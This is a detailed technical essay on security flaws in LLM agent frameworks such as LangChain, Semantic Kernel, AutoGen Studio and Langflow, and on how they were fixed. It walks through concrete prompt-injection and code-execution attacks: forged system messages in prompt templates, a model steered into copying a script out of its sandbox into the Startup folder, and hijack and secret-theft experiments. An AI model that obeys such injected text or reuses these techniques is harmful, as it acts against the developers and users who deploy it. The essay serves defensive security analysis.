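Of the 159 attempted fixes, 43 left the vulnerability exploitable. In 17 of the 43, the developers only added a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. In another 24, they added a filter that attackers could bypass. Filters were the most common fix, used for 93 vulnerabilities, so about a quarter of the filters failed. Developers used an isolated environment for only two vulnerabilities.

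More than half of the failed fixes were for tools that accepted model output. A filter can check that a file path stays inside one folder, but no comparable rule exists for an arbitrary Python program.

Another 12 fixes were safe only if whoever deployed the software configured it correctly. Shen and colleagues doubt that users will always get this right, and the evidence from password storage supports that doubt.

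### LangChain's danger flags

In mid-2024 LangChain tried a different approach. Yurtsev, in *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, added a setting called `allow_dangerous_code` to PALChain and to several agents that answer questions about tables of data. It is off by default, and the program stops with an error unless the developer turns it on:

```python
create_pandas_dataframe_agent(model, table)              # ValueError
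create_pandas_dataframe_agent(model, table,
                              allow_dangerous_code=True)  # accepted
```

Yurtsev wanted to make it "obvious" that these agents ran Python behind the scenes. The function's name suggests only an agent for working with pandas, a library for data tables. With the new setting, developers learn about the danger when they first run the program, even if they never open the security notice.

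This counts as a safe default, but the setting does nothing to make the model's code safer. The error message includes advice to use a sandbox, followed by the name of the setting that removes the error. Changing the setting takes a few seconds, which is less work than setting up a sandbox.

Everyone who uses these agents has to set `allow_dangerous_code=True`, whether or not they have a sandbox, so a reviewer who finds the setting learns only that the program uses one of these agents. By contrast, most pages never need React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, so finding it gives a reviewer good reason to look closer. An interface that required the developer to supply a sandbox would make the safe and unsafe programs look different.

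A warning can also disappear when one framework uses another. Langflow, a tool for building agents from connected components, has a component that answers questions about CSV files (tables stored as plain text). The component uses LangChain's agent. OSV's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026) explains that Langflow's code always set `allow_dangerous_code` to `True`, so people who used the component never saw LangChain's error and had no setting to turn off code execution. Anyone who could message the agent could potentially take over the server. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-27966* lists version 1.8.0 as the fix.

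LangChain has a similar flag, `allow_dangerous_requests`, for tools that send web requests. One of its internal functions also turns this flag on automatically. According to a comment in LangChain's *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool*, this is acceptable because the developer must set another flag first. Langflow could also have required its users to opt in.

### A serialisation flaw and three new defaults

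LangChain changed more of its defaults in December 2025, after a flaw in serialisation. Its `dumps` function serialises a program's objects, converting them to text for storage or transmission, and its `loads` function deserialises the text to rebuild them. LangChain marks its own objects with the key `lc` to distinguish them from ordinary data.

OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) explains that the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, arose because `dumps` did not escape ordinary data containing an `lc` key. If an attacker supplied such data, `loads` treated it as a real LangChain object. One kind of object stands for a secret, such as the password for a model provider's service, and LangChain could replace it with the actual secret from the server's settings.

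GitHub's *GHSA-c67j-w6g6-q2cm* lists model responses among the possible sources of this data, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to get the model to produce it instead of sending it directly. Some applications were vulnerable even though their developers had never called `dumps` or `loads`, because two LangChain functions for streaming results used the faulty serialisation internally.

The patch escapes ordinary data that contains the key, by wrapping it, as Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, describes. This fixes the bug itself. LangChain also changed three defaults for loading, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* and GitHub's advisory describe:

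| Default behaviour when loading | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that LangChain will rebuild | objects from several LangChain packages | only objects from the core package |
| Reading secrets from the server's settings | on | off |
| Jinja2 templates, which can run code | allowed | blocked |

The new defaults limit the damage if another escaping error turns up. They also broke some existing applications, whose developers had to restore the old behaviour or name the objects they needed. But developers can allow one kind of object without allowing all of them, which gives them more precise control than `allow_dangerous_code`.

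This was a framework bug, and nobody could reasonably expect application developers to prevent it. LangChain could fix it without removing a feature, because no one needs ordinary data to turn into a LangChain object. The maintainers of PALChain and the LlamaIndex retriever did not have such an easy fix.

### Who is responsible for safe use

The maintainers' strongest argument is that users sometimes want the dangerous behaviour. MetaGPT is an agent application that writes software and tests it by running it. Shen and colleagues give the example of a program for cleaning up a computer, which has to delete files. A filter that blocked deletion would make MetaGPT useless for this task, but allowing deletion would also let an attacker's program delete files. When researchers reported code execution as a vulnerability, a MetaGPT developer replied that "there is always a tradeoff between security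 and functionality".

The framework also lacks information that the application's developer has, such as whether the person asking LlamaIndex questions is an analyst who may read every table or a stranger on a public website. According to LangChain's security notice, a sandbox has to run outside the Python process that contains the library, so whoever deploys the application must set it up. Both points are correct, and they explain why a filter inside the framework was unlikely to be enough.

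Isolation also has drawbacks. Shen and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users can't easily create a new container (an isolated environment for running software) for every session. A container is also unsuitable when the agent has to make lasting changes, for example to a company database. When a container is used, someone still has to decide whether it should have internet access.

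A framework can offer these features without running model-written code with the application's full permissions by default. PALChain could have refused to start without a connection to a sandbox. A text-to-SQL tool could accept only read-only database accounts unless the developer asks for write access, although a read-only account could still reveal one customer's records to another. Shen and colleagues also recommend replacing a general tool with several narrow ones, such as separate tools for obtaining, processing and charting data. Each tool then needs fewer permissions.

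Better models will make some attacks rarer. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in an application whose agent could be tricked into sending web requests to internal addresses, and found large differences between models. But the developer may switch models later, and the tool will still accept whatever the new model produces.

The case for leaving safety to the application's developer also depends on the developer knowing about the danger and being able to do something about it. Most of the 28 agent developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed had not thought about prompt injection. In Langflow's CSV component, the person building the agent had no control over the setting. After a report about a different Langflow component that runs Python, one of the project's developers wrote that even a sandbox would not stop malicious users and that the "Langflow admin must be aware of it".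 LangChain had left sandboxing to whoever used its code, including Langflow, which left it to the administrator.

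## An unsafe default and an exposed function in Semantic Kernel

PALChain and LlamaIndex's retriever were designed to run model-written code. In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws in its own framework, Semantic Kernel, in features that were not meant to run such code. In one, a search for hotels in a city inserted the city's name into a Python expression and ran it. In the other, a helper function for copying files became a tool that the model could call. Microsoft's security researchers found both flaws, and the Semantic Kernel team fixed them before Microsoft published the details.

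### A hotel search that evaluated Python

To demonstrate the first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. It kept its records in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store, a database that is held in the program's memory and searches by similarity of meaning. The model had a tool called `search_hotels` with one argument, `city`.

When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the tool with the value "Paris". The framework selected the hotels in that city and then ranked them by similarity to the request. To select them, its default filter built a piece of Python and evaluated it. In simplified form:

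```python
source = "lambda x: x.city == '" + city + "'"
matches = eval(source)
found = [h for h in hotels if matches(h)]
```

A lambda is a small function written as a single expression, and this one checks whether a hotel is in the right city. The mistake is the same as in the shop's search tool, but here the text after a stray quotation mark runs as Python instead of SQL. An attacker who could influence the model's choice of city could run commands on the computer hosting the agent. The researchers opened the Windows calculator on their own machine with a single prompt.

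The filter could have compared the two values directly:

```python
found = [h for h in hotels if h.city == city]
```

Here `city` remains a value, as it does in a parameterised query.

An application was vulnerable only if an attacker could get text to the agent and the agent's search tool used the in-memory store with its default filter. The official record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The score reflects what an attacker could do to a vulnerable application and doesn't account for how many applications were vulnerable.

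### From a blocklist to an allowlist

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated that someone might put code in a filter. The framework parsed the expression and applied three protections before evaluating it, but the researchers bypassed all three.

| Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Accept only a lambda expression | A lambda can contain harmful code and still be a valid lambda |
| Reject listed names, such as `eval`, `exec` and `open` | The list left out other names that lead to the same abilities |
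| Remove Python's built-in functions | Code could still load other modules by way of an object's class, as in the later PALChain bypass |

The validator also did not check names looked up in square brackets, though the researchers did not need this gap. Semantic Kernel's protection had more layers than PALChain's blocklists, but it had the same weakness.

Version 1.39.4 of the Python package replaced this approach with one based mainly on allowlists. According to Microsoft, the new validator has four layers:

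- It accepts only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic, fixed values, and conditions joined with "and" or "or".
- It allows calls only to functions on an approved list.
- It still blocks the attributes that lead from an object to its class.
- It accepts only one bare name, the lambda's own parameter (`x` in the hotel search).

An allowlist suits this job well, because a search filter needs very few functions.

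However, none of these layers escapes the value. If the framework still pastes the city between quotation marks, a value containing a quotation mark might change the condition, for example by adding an "or" that makes it true for every record. This would do little harm in a public list of hotels, but it would matter more if an application relied on the filter to keep one customer's records from another. Comparing the values directly would remove both dangers.

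### A download helper that became a tool

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in a feature designed for safety. `SessionsPythonPlugin` lets an agent run Python in a sandbox on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so it provides the isolation that PALChain lacked. The sandbox has its own files, so helper functions copy files between it and the host, the computer running the agent. These helpers have to run on the host.

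Developers who use Semantic Kernel's .NET version turn a function into a tool by writing the annotation `[KernelFunction]` above it. The framework then describes the function and its parameters to the model. Someone at Microsoft had accidentally put this annotation on the download helper. Simplified, the code looked like this:

```csharp
[KernelFunction]        // removed in version 1.71.0
public async Task DownloadFileAsync(string remoteFileName,
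                                    string localFilePath)
```

The `localFilePath` parameter sets where the file is saved on the host. The annotation let the model supply this value, and the function accepted any path.

An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the model write a harmful script inside the sandbox, where it could not affect the host. A further instruction could make the model download the script into the host's Windows Startup folder. The script would then run outside the sandbox the next time a user signed in, without the attacker having to find a fault in the sandbox itself.

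The upload helper in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could use prompt injection to copy a file of passwords or keys into the sandbox.

Removing the annotation from the download helper stopped the attack at the step where the script left the sandbox. The framework no longer describes the helper to the model or runs it when the model outputs a call to it, so even an attacker who fully controls the model's output can't reach it. The model can still write a harmful script, but the script stays in the sandbox.

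Developers can still call the helper from their own code, perhaps with a file name that came from a user or a model, so Microsoft added a check on the path. The check first resolves the full path, including parts such as `..` (the folder above), and then accepts it only if it lies inside a permitted folder. The order matters because a path can start in a permitted folder and then use `..` to leave it. Microsoft describes the similar protection for uploads as opt-in, and the password experiments suggest that many developers will not turn on such a protection.

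For developers who could not upgrade immediately, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* suggests writing a function invocation filter (code that the framework runs around each tool call) that compares the path with a list of allowed locations. This would work only for developers who had already heard about the flaw.

### What a developer could have noticed

A developer using the hotel search would have had little reason to suspect the first flaw. The application's own code defined a tool with a city argument and did not call `eval`. The name "in-memory" might suggest that the store is for testing, but the obvious reason would be that its contents disappear when the program stops, not that it has a security flaw. MITRE's record and GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) both advise against using the store in production, but they appeared on 19 February 2026, when the fix was already available.

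The exposed download helper was easier to find, at least in principle. Developers could have seen it in the list of tools sent to the model, or seen the annotation in the framework's source code. But people choose a sandbox plugin so that they don't have to work out how to isolate the model's code themselves. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) describes those affected simply as developers whose .NET applications use the plugin, so developers did not have to misuse it to be at risk.

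Both flaws are therefore framework bugs. Application developers had not pasted untrusted text into code or chosen to let the model write files on the host, and a new release fixed both flaws without requiring them to redesign their agents.

The download flaw is still relevant to the flaws that application developers write, because these developers use the same annotation for their own tools. Someone working on the framework exposed a dangerous function with one line, and the program continued to work normally. An application developer could easily do the same with a function that deletes files or sends email. One accident can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that expertise alone is not enough to prevent it.

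### Choosing which parameters the model may set

The `[KernelFunction]` annotation on the download helper had two effects. It let the model call the function, and it let the model choose every argument. A framework could make the developer decide these separately. The following Python is an invented example of how that might look:

```python
@tool(model_sets=["title", "text"])
def save_report(title, text, folder):
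    ...

agent.add_tool(save_report, folder="/srv/reports")
```

The framework would describe only `title` and `text` to the model and take `folder` from the developer. If the developer omitted the list or the folder, the program would stop with an error. An accidental annotation like the one on the download helper would then cause a visible failure, as Green and Smith recommend, instead of silently giving the model control of a path.

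The main argument against this design is that it adds work to every tool, and for many tools the model needs to set all the parameters. Developers might list every parameter out of habit, or a coding assistant might do it for them. A reviewer would then learn as little from the list as from LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` setting.

The declaration also can't make a value safe if the model is allowed to choose it. It would not have prevented the hotel flaw, because the model has to choose the city. In the example above, `save_report` would still need to check the title if the function used it as a file name.

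Even so, requiring the declaration seems worthwhile for tools that handle file paths, web addresses, account numbers or email recipients, because developers often know these values in advance. Microsoft advises developers to treat any parameter the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it, and an explicit list would at least show them which parameters those are. An experiment could test whether developers restrict the list sensibly or include every parameter.

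### AutoGen Studio and the trusted local computer

Microsoft later described a related flaw in AutoGen Studio, a graphical tool for trying out agents built with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. AutoGen Studio runs as a web server on the developer's computer. It can start programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. If an agent on the same computer opened a web page, the page could use this feature to run any command under the developer's account.

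Three weaknesses made this possible:

- The server accepted connections from its own computer, which should have kept out hostile websites. A page opened by an agent's browser on that computer could get past this check.
- The login check skipped MCP connections because its designers expected the MCP code to check users itself. The MCP code did not, so turning on login for the rest of AutoGen Studio made no difference.
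- The server took the command to run from the address used to open the connection, without comparing it with a list of permitted programs.

The model only had to open the attacker's page, perhaps because a user had asked for a summary, and the page's own code carried out the attack. Because the model did not have to follow a hidden instruction, better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attack.

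The maintainers changed the server so that it stores the command itself and the connection supplies only an identifier. They also made MCP connections go through the normal login check. This was another framework bug, but the vulnerable MCP feature never appeared in a package on PyPI, so only the few developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its development code were at risk.

### Langflow's automatic login

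Langflow's defaults did much more damage, because people were running its published versions on servers attackers could reach. Its `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` setting was on by default and signed everyone in as a superuser, an administrator with full control. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) explains that the server gave a superuser token, which works like a temporary password, to anyone on the network who requested one.

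With this token, an attacker could use an endpoint (an address where a server accepts requests) that checked Python code for custom components. It did this by passing the code to `exec`, which is dangerous even if the code only defines a function, because Python runs some parts of a definition immediately. For example, if a function has the default argument `created=datetime.now()`, Python calls `now` when it defines the function. An attacker could put a harmful call in the same position.

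CVE-2026-9198 covers the two faults together. Someone without an account could take over any Langflow server that used the default settings and was reachable over the network. This injection flaw did not involve a language model.

The same endpoint did not require a login until version 1.3.0, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). Later versions required one but still ran the submitted code, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026). With automatic login turned on, the requirement gave very little protection.

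Another Langflow component, a Python interpreter, let developers list the modules that code could import, and by default the list contained only `math`. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* points out that Python supplies its built-in functions automatically unless a program explicitly removes them, which Langflow had not done. Code could therefore still import modules that weren't on the list. Automatic login again let people without an account exploit the flaw.

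Unlike the Semantic Kernel flaws, the danger of automatic login was documented. An earlier version of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* told users never to expose the server directly to the internet without security measures, and to turn automatic login off. The same page listed the setting as on by default and said a future release would change that. Someone who read this warning and still put an unprotected server online shares responsibility for the result. But many people install software without reading about its authentication settings, and a safe default would have protected them.

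Langflow changed its defaults slowly, partly to keep existing installations working. Version 1.5 could require a key for requests from other programs, but a bypass was on by default. Version 1.6 turned the bypass off but left automatic login on in the visual editor.

In October 2026, IBM disclosed two more critical flaws in Langflow that attackers could use without an account. One came from an incomplete fix to automatic login. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that earlier fixes shortened the life of the superuser tokens but didn't stop the server from issuing them to strangers. The other flaw let outsiders run code through Langflow's MCP connection.

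Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixed both flaws and turned automatic login off by default. Upgrading may still leave an older server open. According to Langflow's current documentation, an existing setting of `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=true` overrides the new default, and turning automatic login off does not cancel sessions or keys that the server has already issued.

### Confirmed attacks and fixes

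On 4 August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2026-9198 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail*. Government agencies had three days to act. The table compares the main flaws.

| Flaw | Who was at fault | Confirmed attacks | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, search filter (CVE-2026-26030) | framework | none known to CISA on 20 February 2026 | Python version 1.39.4 |
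| Semantic Kernel, download helper (CVE-2026-25592) | framework | none known to CISA on 9 February 2026 | .NET version 1.71.0 |
| AutoGen Studio, MCP connection | framework | none reported by Microsoft | development code, before any PyPI release |
| Langflow, code check without login (CVE-2025-3248) | framework | yes, in CISA's catalogue since 5 May 2025 | 1.3.0 |
| Langflow, automatic login and code check (CVE-2026-9198) | framework, through a bug and an unsafe default | yes, in CISA's catalogue since 4 August 2026 | 1.10.1 |
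| Langflow, October 2026 flaws (CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186) | framework, through bugs and an unsafe default | none publicly confirmed by early November 2026 | 1.13.0 |

The table doesn't include every attack on Langflow. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks through another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, and Trent writes that criminals used CVE-2025-3248 in ransomware campaigns. By 30 October, CISA's catalogue contained six Langflow flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Versions 1.3.0 and 1.10.1 fixed the flaws listed beside them but still have the October flaws, so Langflow users need at least version 1.13.0.

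Attackers may have preferred Langflow because they could search the internet for its servers and send each one the same requests. An attack on Semantic Kernel requires an agent with a particular feature and a model that passes on the attacker's text in a usable form. CISA marked both Semantic Kernel flaws as unsuitable for automated attacks.

CISA assessed Semantic Kernel in February, about three months before Microsoft published the details and a practice version of the hotel agent for people to attack. Those assessments can't show whether anyone has exploited the flaws since. Microsoft advises companies to look for suspicious activity from the whole period they ran a vulnerable version, because installing the fix won't reveal an earlier break-in.

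## HTML escaping in Semantic Kernel's prompt templates

Semantic Kernel's prompt templates had a weakness similar to that of its hotel search, which pasted a city name into Python code. The templates pasted customers' text into a tagged document that the framework then parsed. For the templates, Microsoft chose a safe default, announcing in August 2024 that Semantic Kernel would encode values inserted into a prompt unless the developer turned encoding off.

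### How a customer could forge a system message

In the shop's Python program, the developer creates each message separately and gives it a role. A Semantic Kernel developer can instead write the whole conversation as one template. Each message goes between tags in the style of XML, a text format that marks the parts of a document much as HTML does, and the opening tag names the message's role. The framework fills the slots in the template, and an XML parser then splits the result into separate messages for the model.

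Suppose the shop's template has a system message with the developer's directions, followed by a user message with a slot for the customer's email. A customer could start the email with a tag that closes the user message, add a tag that opens a system message, and then write "Approve every refund". The template's own closing tag would end the forged message, so the XML would still be valid. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) demonstrates this kind of attack. The table shows the customer's email at each stage.

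| Stage | Without encoding | With encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Filled template | the customer's tags look just like the developer's | `<` and `>` in the email have become `&lt;` and `&gt;` |
| Messages the parser produces | the developer's system message, an empty user message and a second system message | the developer's system message and one user message |
| Role of "Approve every refund" | system | user |

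The developer correctly put the email in a user message, but the parser moved part of it into the forged message. That message reaches the model with the same role as the developer's directions, and nothing in it shows that a customer wrote it.

In Microsoft's second example, the input closes the text part of a user message and adds an image from an external URL. The message keeps the same role but now includes an image the attacker chose, which could itself contain instructions.

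Templates can also call functions and insert the results. If a function extracts details from an email, whoever wrote the email could forge a message without using the application.

### Encode, parse, decode

Semantic Kernel prevents these attacks in three steps. In outline, and in Python:

```python
prompt = fill(template, email=html.escape(email))   # encode
messages = parse_tags(prompt)                       # assign roles
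for m in messages:
    m.text = html.unescape(m.text)                  # decode
```

Escaping works because the parser assigns every message its role before the customer's tags are decoded. The parser therefore treats the tags as ordinary text. Decoding then restores the angle brackets, and the model receives the email exactly as the customer wrote it.

A customer can't get around this by encoding the tags in advance. HTML encoding also rewrites the ampersand, so `&lt;` in an email becomes `&amp;lt;`, which is then decoded to `&lt;` rather than `<`.

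The encoding has to cover the characters that the parser treats as special. Semantic Kernel also supports Liquid, a template language mostly used for web pages, and its Liquid templates could mark a new message with a role's name followed by a colon. HTML encoding doesn't change colons, so it would not have stopped a customer from forging a role this way. In May 2024, the code change *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Liquid Templates* (LittleLittleCloud, 2024) solved this by also replacing each colon in an inserted value with `&#58;` and restoring it after the template was filled.

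An earlier version of the change used the letter Ġ in place of a colon. Any genuine Ġ, a letter in Maltese, would have come back as a colon. Contextual escaping in web pages also matches the encoding to whatever parses the text next.

### Turning the encoding off

Some developers need to insert tags. For example, they may keep a complete system message, tags included, in a variable. The setting `AllowDangerouslySetContent` lets them do this at three levels:

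- for one variable
- for the results of all functions called in one template
- for everything inserted into any template made by the same factory (the object that creates templates), which restores the old behaviour

The first level is the safest because it trusts only one value.

The setting's name resembles React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, but it replaced a clearer one, `AllowUnsafeContent`, which Microsoft used in its 2024 announcement. Microsoft's *PromptTemplateConfig Class* lists only the new name, while a quiz in Microsoft's online training still offers the old one as the way to trust a value. A C# program that uses the old name with a current version of Semantic Kernel should fail to compile, which at least leaves the protection on.

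A badly worded description could do more harm. Microsoft's *YAML schema reference for Semantic Kernel prompts* defines the setting as "whether to handle the variable value as potential dangerous content" and gives its default as false. A developer who read only that sentence might set it to true for a customer's email as a precaution, which would turn the encoding off. A tip further down explains the setting correctly. It advises leaving the setting at false for chat models but allows true for other services, such as image generators, where a more complex prompt may be useful.

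### An error for objects and lists

The 2024 announcement promised to encode "all inserted content", but the framework automatically encoded only strings, according to Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025). If a developer passed a list, or an object such as a customer record, the framework did not encode the text inside it, which developers who relied on the announcement had no reason to expect.

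Since August 2025, Semantic Kernel has raised an error when a developer passes such a value with automatic encoding on. Microsoft's explanation is that the framework can't reliably encode nested fields without corrupting some data or leaving some unprotected. The developer has to encode each field by hand and then turn off the automatic encoding for that variable. Shortened from Microsoft's Python example:

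```python
arguments = {"customer": {"name": form.name}}           # now an error

arguments = {"customer": {"name": escape(form.name)}}   # accepted with
InputVariable(name="customer",                          # this setting
              allow_dangerously_set_content=True)
```

The error is an improvement because it stops the program at a gap that developers could not notice before. But developers can remove the error just by changing the setting, as with LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code`. A hurried developer could then forget to call `escape`, or call it for the first name but not the last name. A reviewer who finds the setting has to check every field to know whether the program is safe.

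For a record with a few known fields, it would be safer to pass each field as a separate string:

```python
arguments = {"customer_name": form.name}    # encoded automatically
```

This doesn't suit a chat history, which has no fixed length. The framework could offer a message type that encodes its own text, so that developers could use a list without turning off a protection.

The change also affects Microsoft's own examples. *Using Liquid prompt template syntax with Semantic Kernel* passes a customer record as an object and the chat history as a list. In June 2026, the example still did not encode the fields or change the setting, so it should now cause an error. The chat history contains the user's question, so in older versions the automatic encoding would have skipped the text an attacker could most easily control.

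### Rashidi's experiment with seven styles

HTML encoding rewrites only a few characters, and developers have many ways to mark roles without them. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) measured how much this matters in prompts built with Handlebars, a template language that Semantic Kernel also supports. Handlebars escapes a value in double braces, such as `{{document}}`, and inserts it raw if the braces are triple, as in `{{{document}}}`.

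Rashidi wrote 16 scenarios covering eight kinds of application, including customer support and email triage. Each prompt contained a secret, an instruction never to reveal it, a legitimate task and a slot for external text. The attacker controlled only that slot and attempted either a hijack, which succeeded if the model abandoned its task and output a chosen marker, or a theft, which succeeded if the model revealed the secret.

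Each scenario appeared in seven styles. In six of them, the template used a particular kind of role marker, which the attacker's text imitated. The seventh was a control with no role markers, in which the attacker just wrote an instruction. Rashidi ran every combination three times on four models, for a total of 5,760 trials that cost $1.63. In the 384 trials without an attack, the models never produced the marker or the secret.

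Before using any model, Rashidi checked which markers the escaping left unchanged. The table shows the share left unchanged for each style and how often the hijack succeeded against GPT-4o mini.

| Style of role marker | Share that survives escaping | Hijacks, raw slot | Hijacks, escaped slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 1.00 | 88% | 88% |
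| Speaker's name and a colon | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 0.33 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, a format from OpenAI | 0.00 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama-3 | 0.00 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | 0.00 | 94% | 75% |

ChatML, Llama-3 and XML markers all contain angle brackets, so escaping changes them all. Markdown headings begin with hash signs, which HTML encoding leaves unchanged. Llama-2 uses both angle and square brackets, and escaping leaves only the square-bracket markers unchanged. The paper's conclusion describes three of the seven styles as fully exposed, but this table supports that for only two, unless the control counts as the third.

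The hijack results mostly follow the markers' survival rates. Escaping made a large difference for Llama-2 and Llama-3, a smaller one for XML, and none where the markers survived. Each percentage comes from only 48 trials (16 prompts, each used three times), so the figures for individual styles are rough.

The next table combines all seven styles.

| Model | Hijacks, raw | Hijacks, escaped | Thefts, raw | Thefts, escaped |
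|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Escaping produced a statistically significant reduction in hijacks for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. None of the differences in thefts was significant. Rashidi's test treats the three runs as independent, but they were nearly identical because they used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. Allowing for that, GPT-4o mini's fall from 68% to 54% is still probably real, but the smaller fall for GPT-3.5 Turbo is doubtful.

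The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of slot. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack, while GPT-4.1 mini did no better than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of these models is current, so the percentages are a poor measure of present risk. The survival rates are still valid because they depend only on which characters Handlebars escapes.

Escaping has a limit that is not visible in the averages. The control, a plain instruction with no forged role, hijacked GPT-4o mini in about nine trials out of ten, with or without escaping. Imitating the ChatML, Llama-2 or Llama-3 markers succeeded less often. Rashidi did not try the plain instruction inside those three templates, so the styles are not strictly comparable. Still, an attacker who found that escaping had blocked a forged role could try a plain instruction next.

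### How well the experiment fits Semantic Kernel

Rashidi filled each template and sent the whole text to the model as a single user message. The paper describes Semantic Kernel's Handlebars templates as working this way, but according to Microsoft, Semantic Kernel parses the filled template into separate messages for a chat model and decodes their text.

In the escaped trials, the models received `&lt;` where the attacker had written an angle bracket. Semantic Kernel changes `&lt;` back to an angle bracket before a chat model receives the text. The fall from 68% to 54% comes from the escaped text, so it can't be used to estimate how much Semantic Kernel's default helps.

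No parser assigned roles in the raw trials, so a forged marker could only look like the start of a system message. In Semantic Kernel without encoding, the right tag would create an actual system message. None of Rashidi's seven styles includes the tag that Microsoft's parser detects, so the experiment did not test the attack that the default encoding was designed to stop.

Rashidi's developer instructions were also inside the user message, beside the attacker's text. The separate system message said only that the model was a helpful assistant. Some models are trained to rank system messages above user messages, but here that training could not help them rank the developer's instructions above the attacker's text. The attacks might have succeeded less often if the developer's instructions had been in the system message.

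Rashidi acknowledges the single message as the most important limitation and expects it to make the results conservative for some software that runs models locally, because that software may convert a marker in the text into the special token that starts a new message. The argument is reasonable for those systems, but the design still doesn't match Semantic Kernel's chat models.

The experiment better fits the many programs whose developers fill a template themselves and send the result as one string. Microsoft's *Enhanced templating in Semantic Kernel for Python* (2024) also describes an exception within Semantic Kernel. Text-completion services, which continue a piece of text and have no separate messages, received the filled template directly.

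The paper is wrong that Handlebars is Semantic Kernel's default template format. The same Microsoft post says the default is the framework's own format, `semantic-kernel`, and the reference for `PromptTemplateConfig` confirms this for .NET. Microsoft recommends Handlebars and Liquid to developers who need more features, such as loops. Rashidi cites Microsoft's Handlebars guide, but the guide's Japanese edition, *セマンティック カーネルでの Handlebars プロンプト テンプレート構文の使用*, says only that Semantic Kernel supports the format. To use Handlebars in .NET, developers have to install a separate package and select the format by name. The error does not affect the survival rates, but it makes the problem sound more common among Semantic Kernel users than the evidence shows.

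Rashidi also writes that developers get no warning about which markers escaping misses. Handlebars' *Security* does caution that HTML escaping depends on context and does not make a value safe everywhere, but its advice is about web pages, and a developer could easily miss its relevance to prompts.

### The cost of escaping without decoding

Rashidi advises leaving escaping on, since it is "free and harmless", and adding a real separation between instructions and data. Adding the separation is sound advice, but escaping can cause problems when nothing decodes the text afterwards. LangChain's *How do I prevent HTML tags from being escaped in prompts* addresses users whose automatic evaluations failed because the prompt contained encoded tags instead of real ones, and tells them to switch to triple braces.

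Turning the encoding off fixes the evaluations by removing the protection, and a developer who gets used to doing this may do the same with a customer's email. Semantic Kernel decodes the text before the model receives it, so developers have less reason to turn the encoding off. The problem can return if another function reads an inserted value before it is decoded. For example, a function that parses JSON will fail if it receives `&quot;` in place of quotation marks.

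### What the encoding leaves to the model

Semantic Kernel's encoding protects the parser that assigns roles. If the developer leaves the default on and passes strings, a customer's text can't close its own message or start a new one, whichever model the application uses. This is the same kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database.

HTML encoding does not affect how the model interprets the text. An email that asks for a refund in plain English contains no tags, so encoding and decoding leave it unchanged, and the model may still obey it. An email full of forged tags also reaches the model intact after decoding. The model might treat those tags as a sign of authority even though the message has the user role, which is a model failure that encoding can't prevent.

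The developer also decides which message a slot belongs to, and Microsoft's own examples handle this badly. The Handlebars and Liquid guides both describe an assistant for an outdoor equipment shop and put the customer's first and last names in the system message. If customers type their own names when they register, one of them could enter an instruction as a surname. It would need no special characters, and the model would receive it as part of the developer's directions. The example tells the model to keep its rules confidential and permanent, but that doesn't guarantee the model will ignore the customer's instruction. Putting the customer's details in a user message would be better.

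In the same examples, a slot also sets the role of each message in the chat history. If a website stored the history in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each request, the visitor could change the role of their own message from "user" to "system". Encoding wouldn't prevent this, because the word "system" contains no characters that need encoding. The server needs to set the roles itself or accept only the ones it expects.

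Another parser may also process the text after Semantic Kernel does. If a local server converts ChatML markers into special tokens wherever they appear, an attacker could use the decoded email to forge a role. The server then needs its own protection that covers the markers it recognizes.

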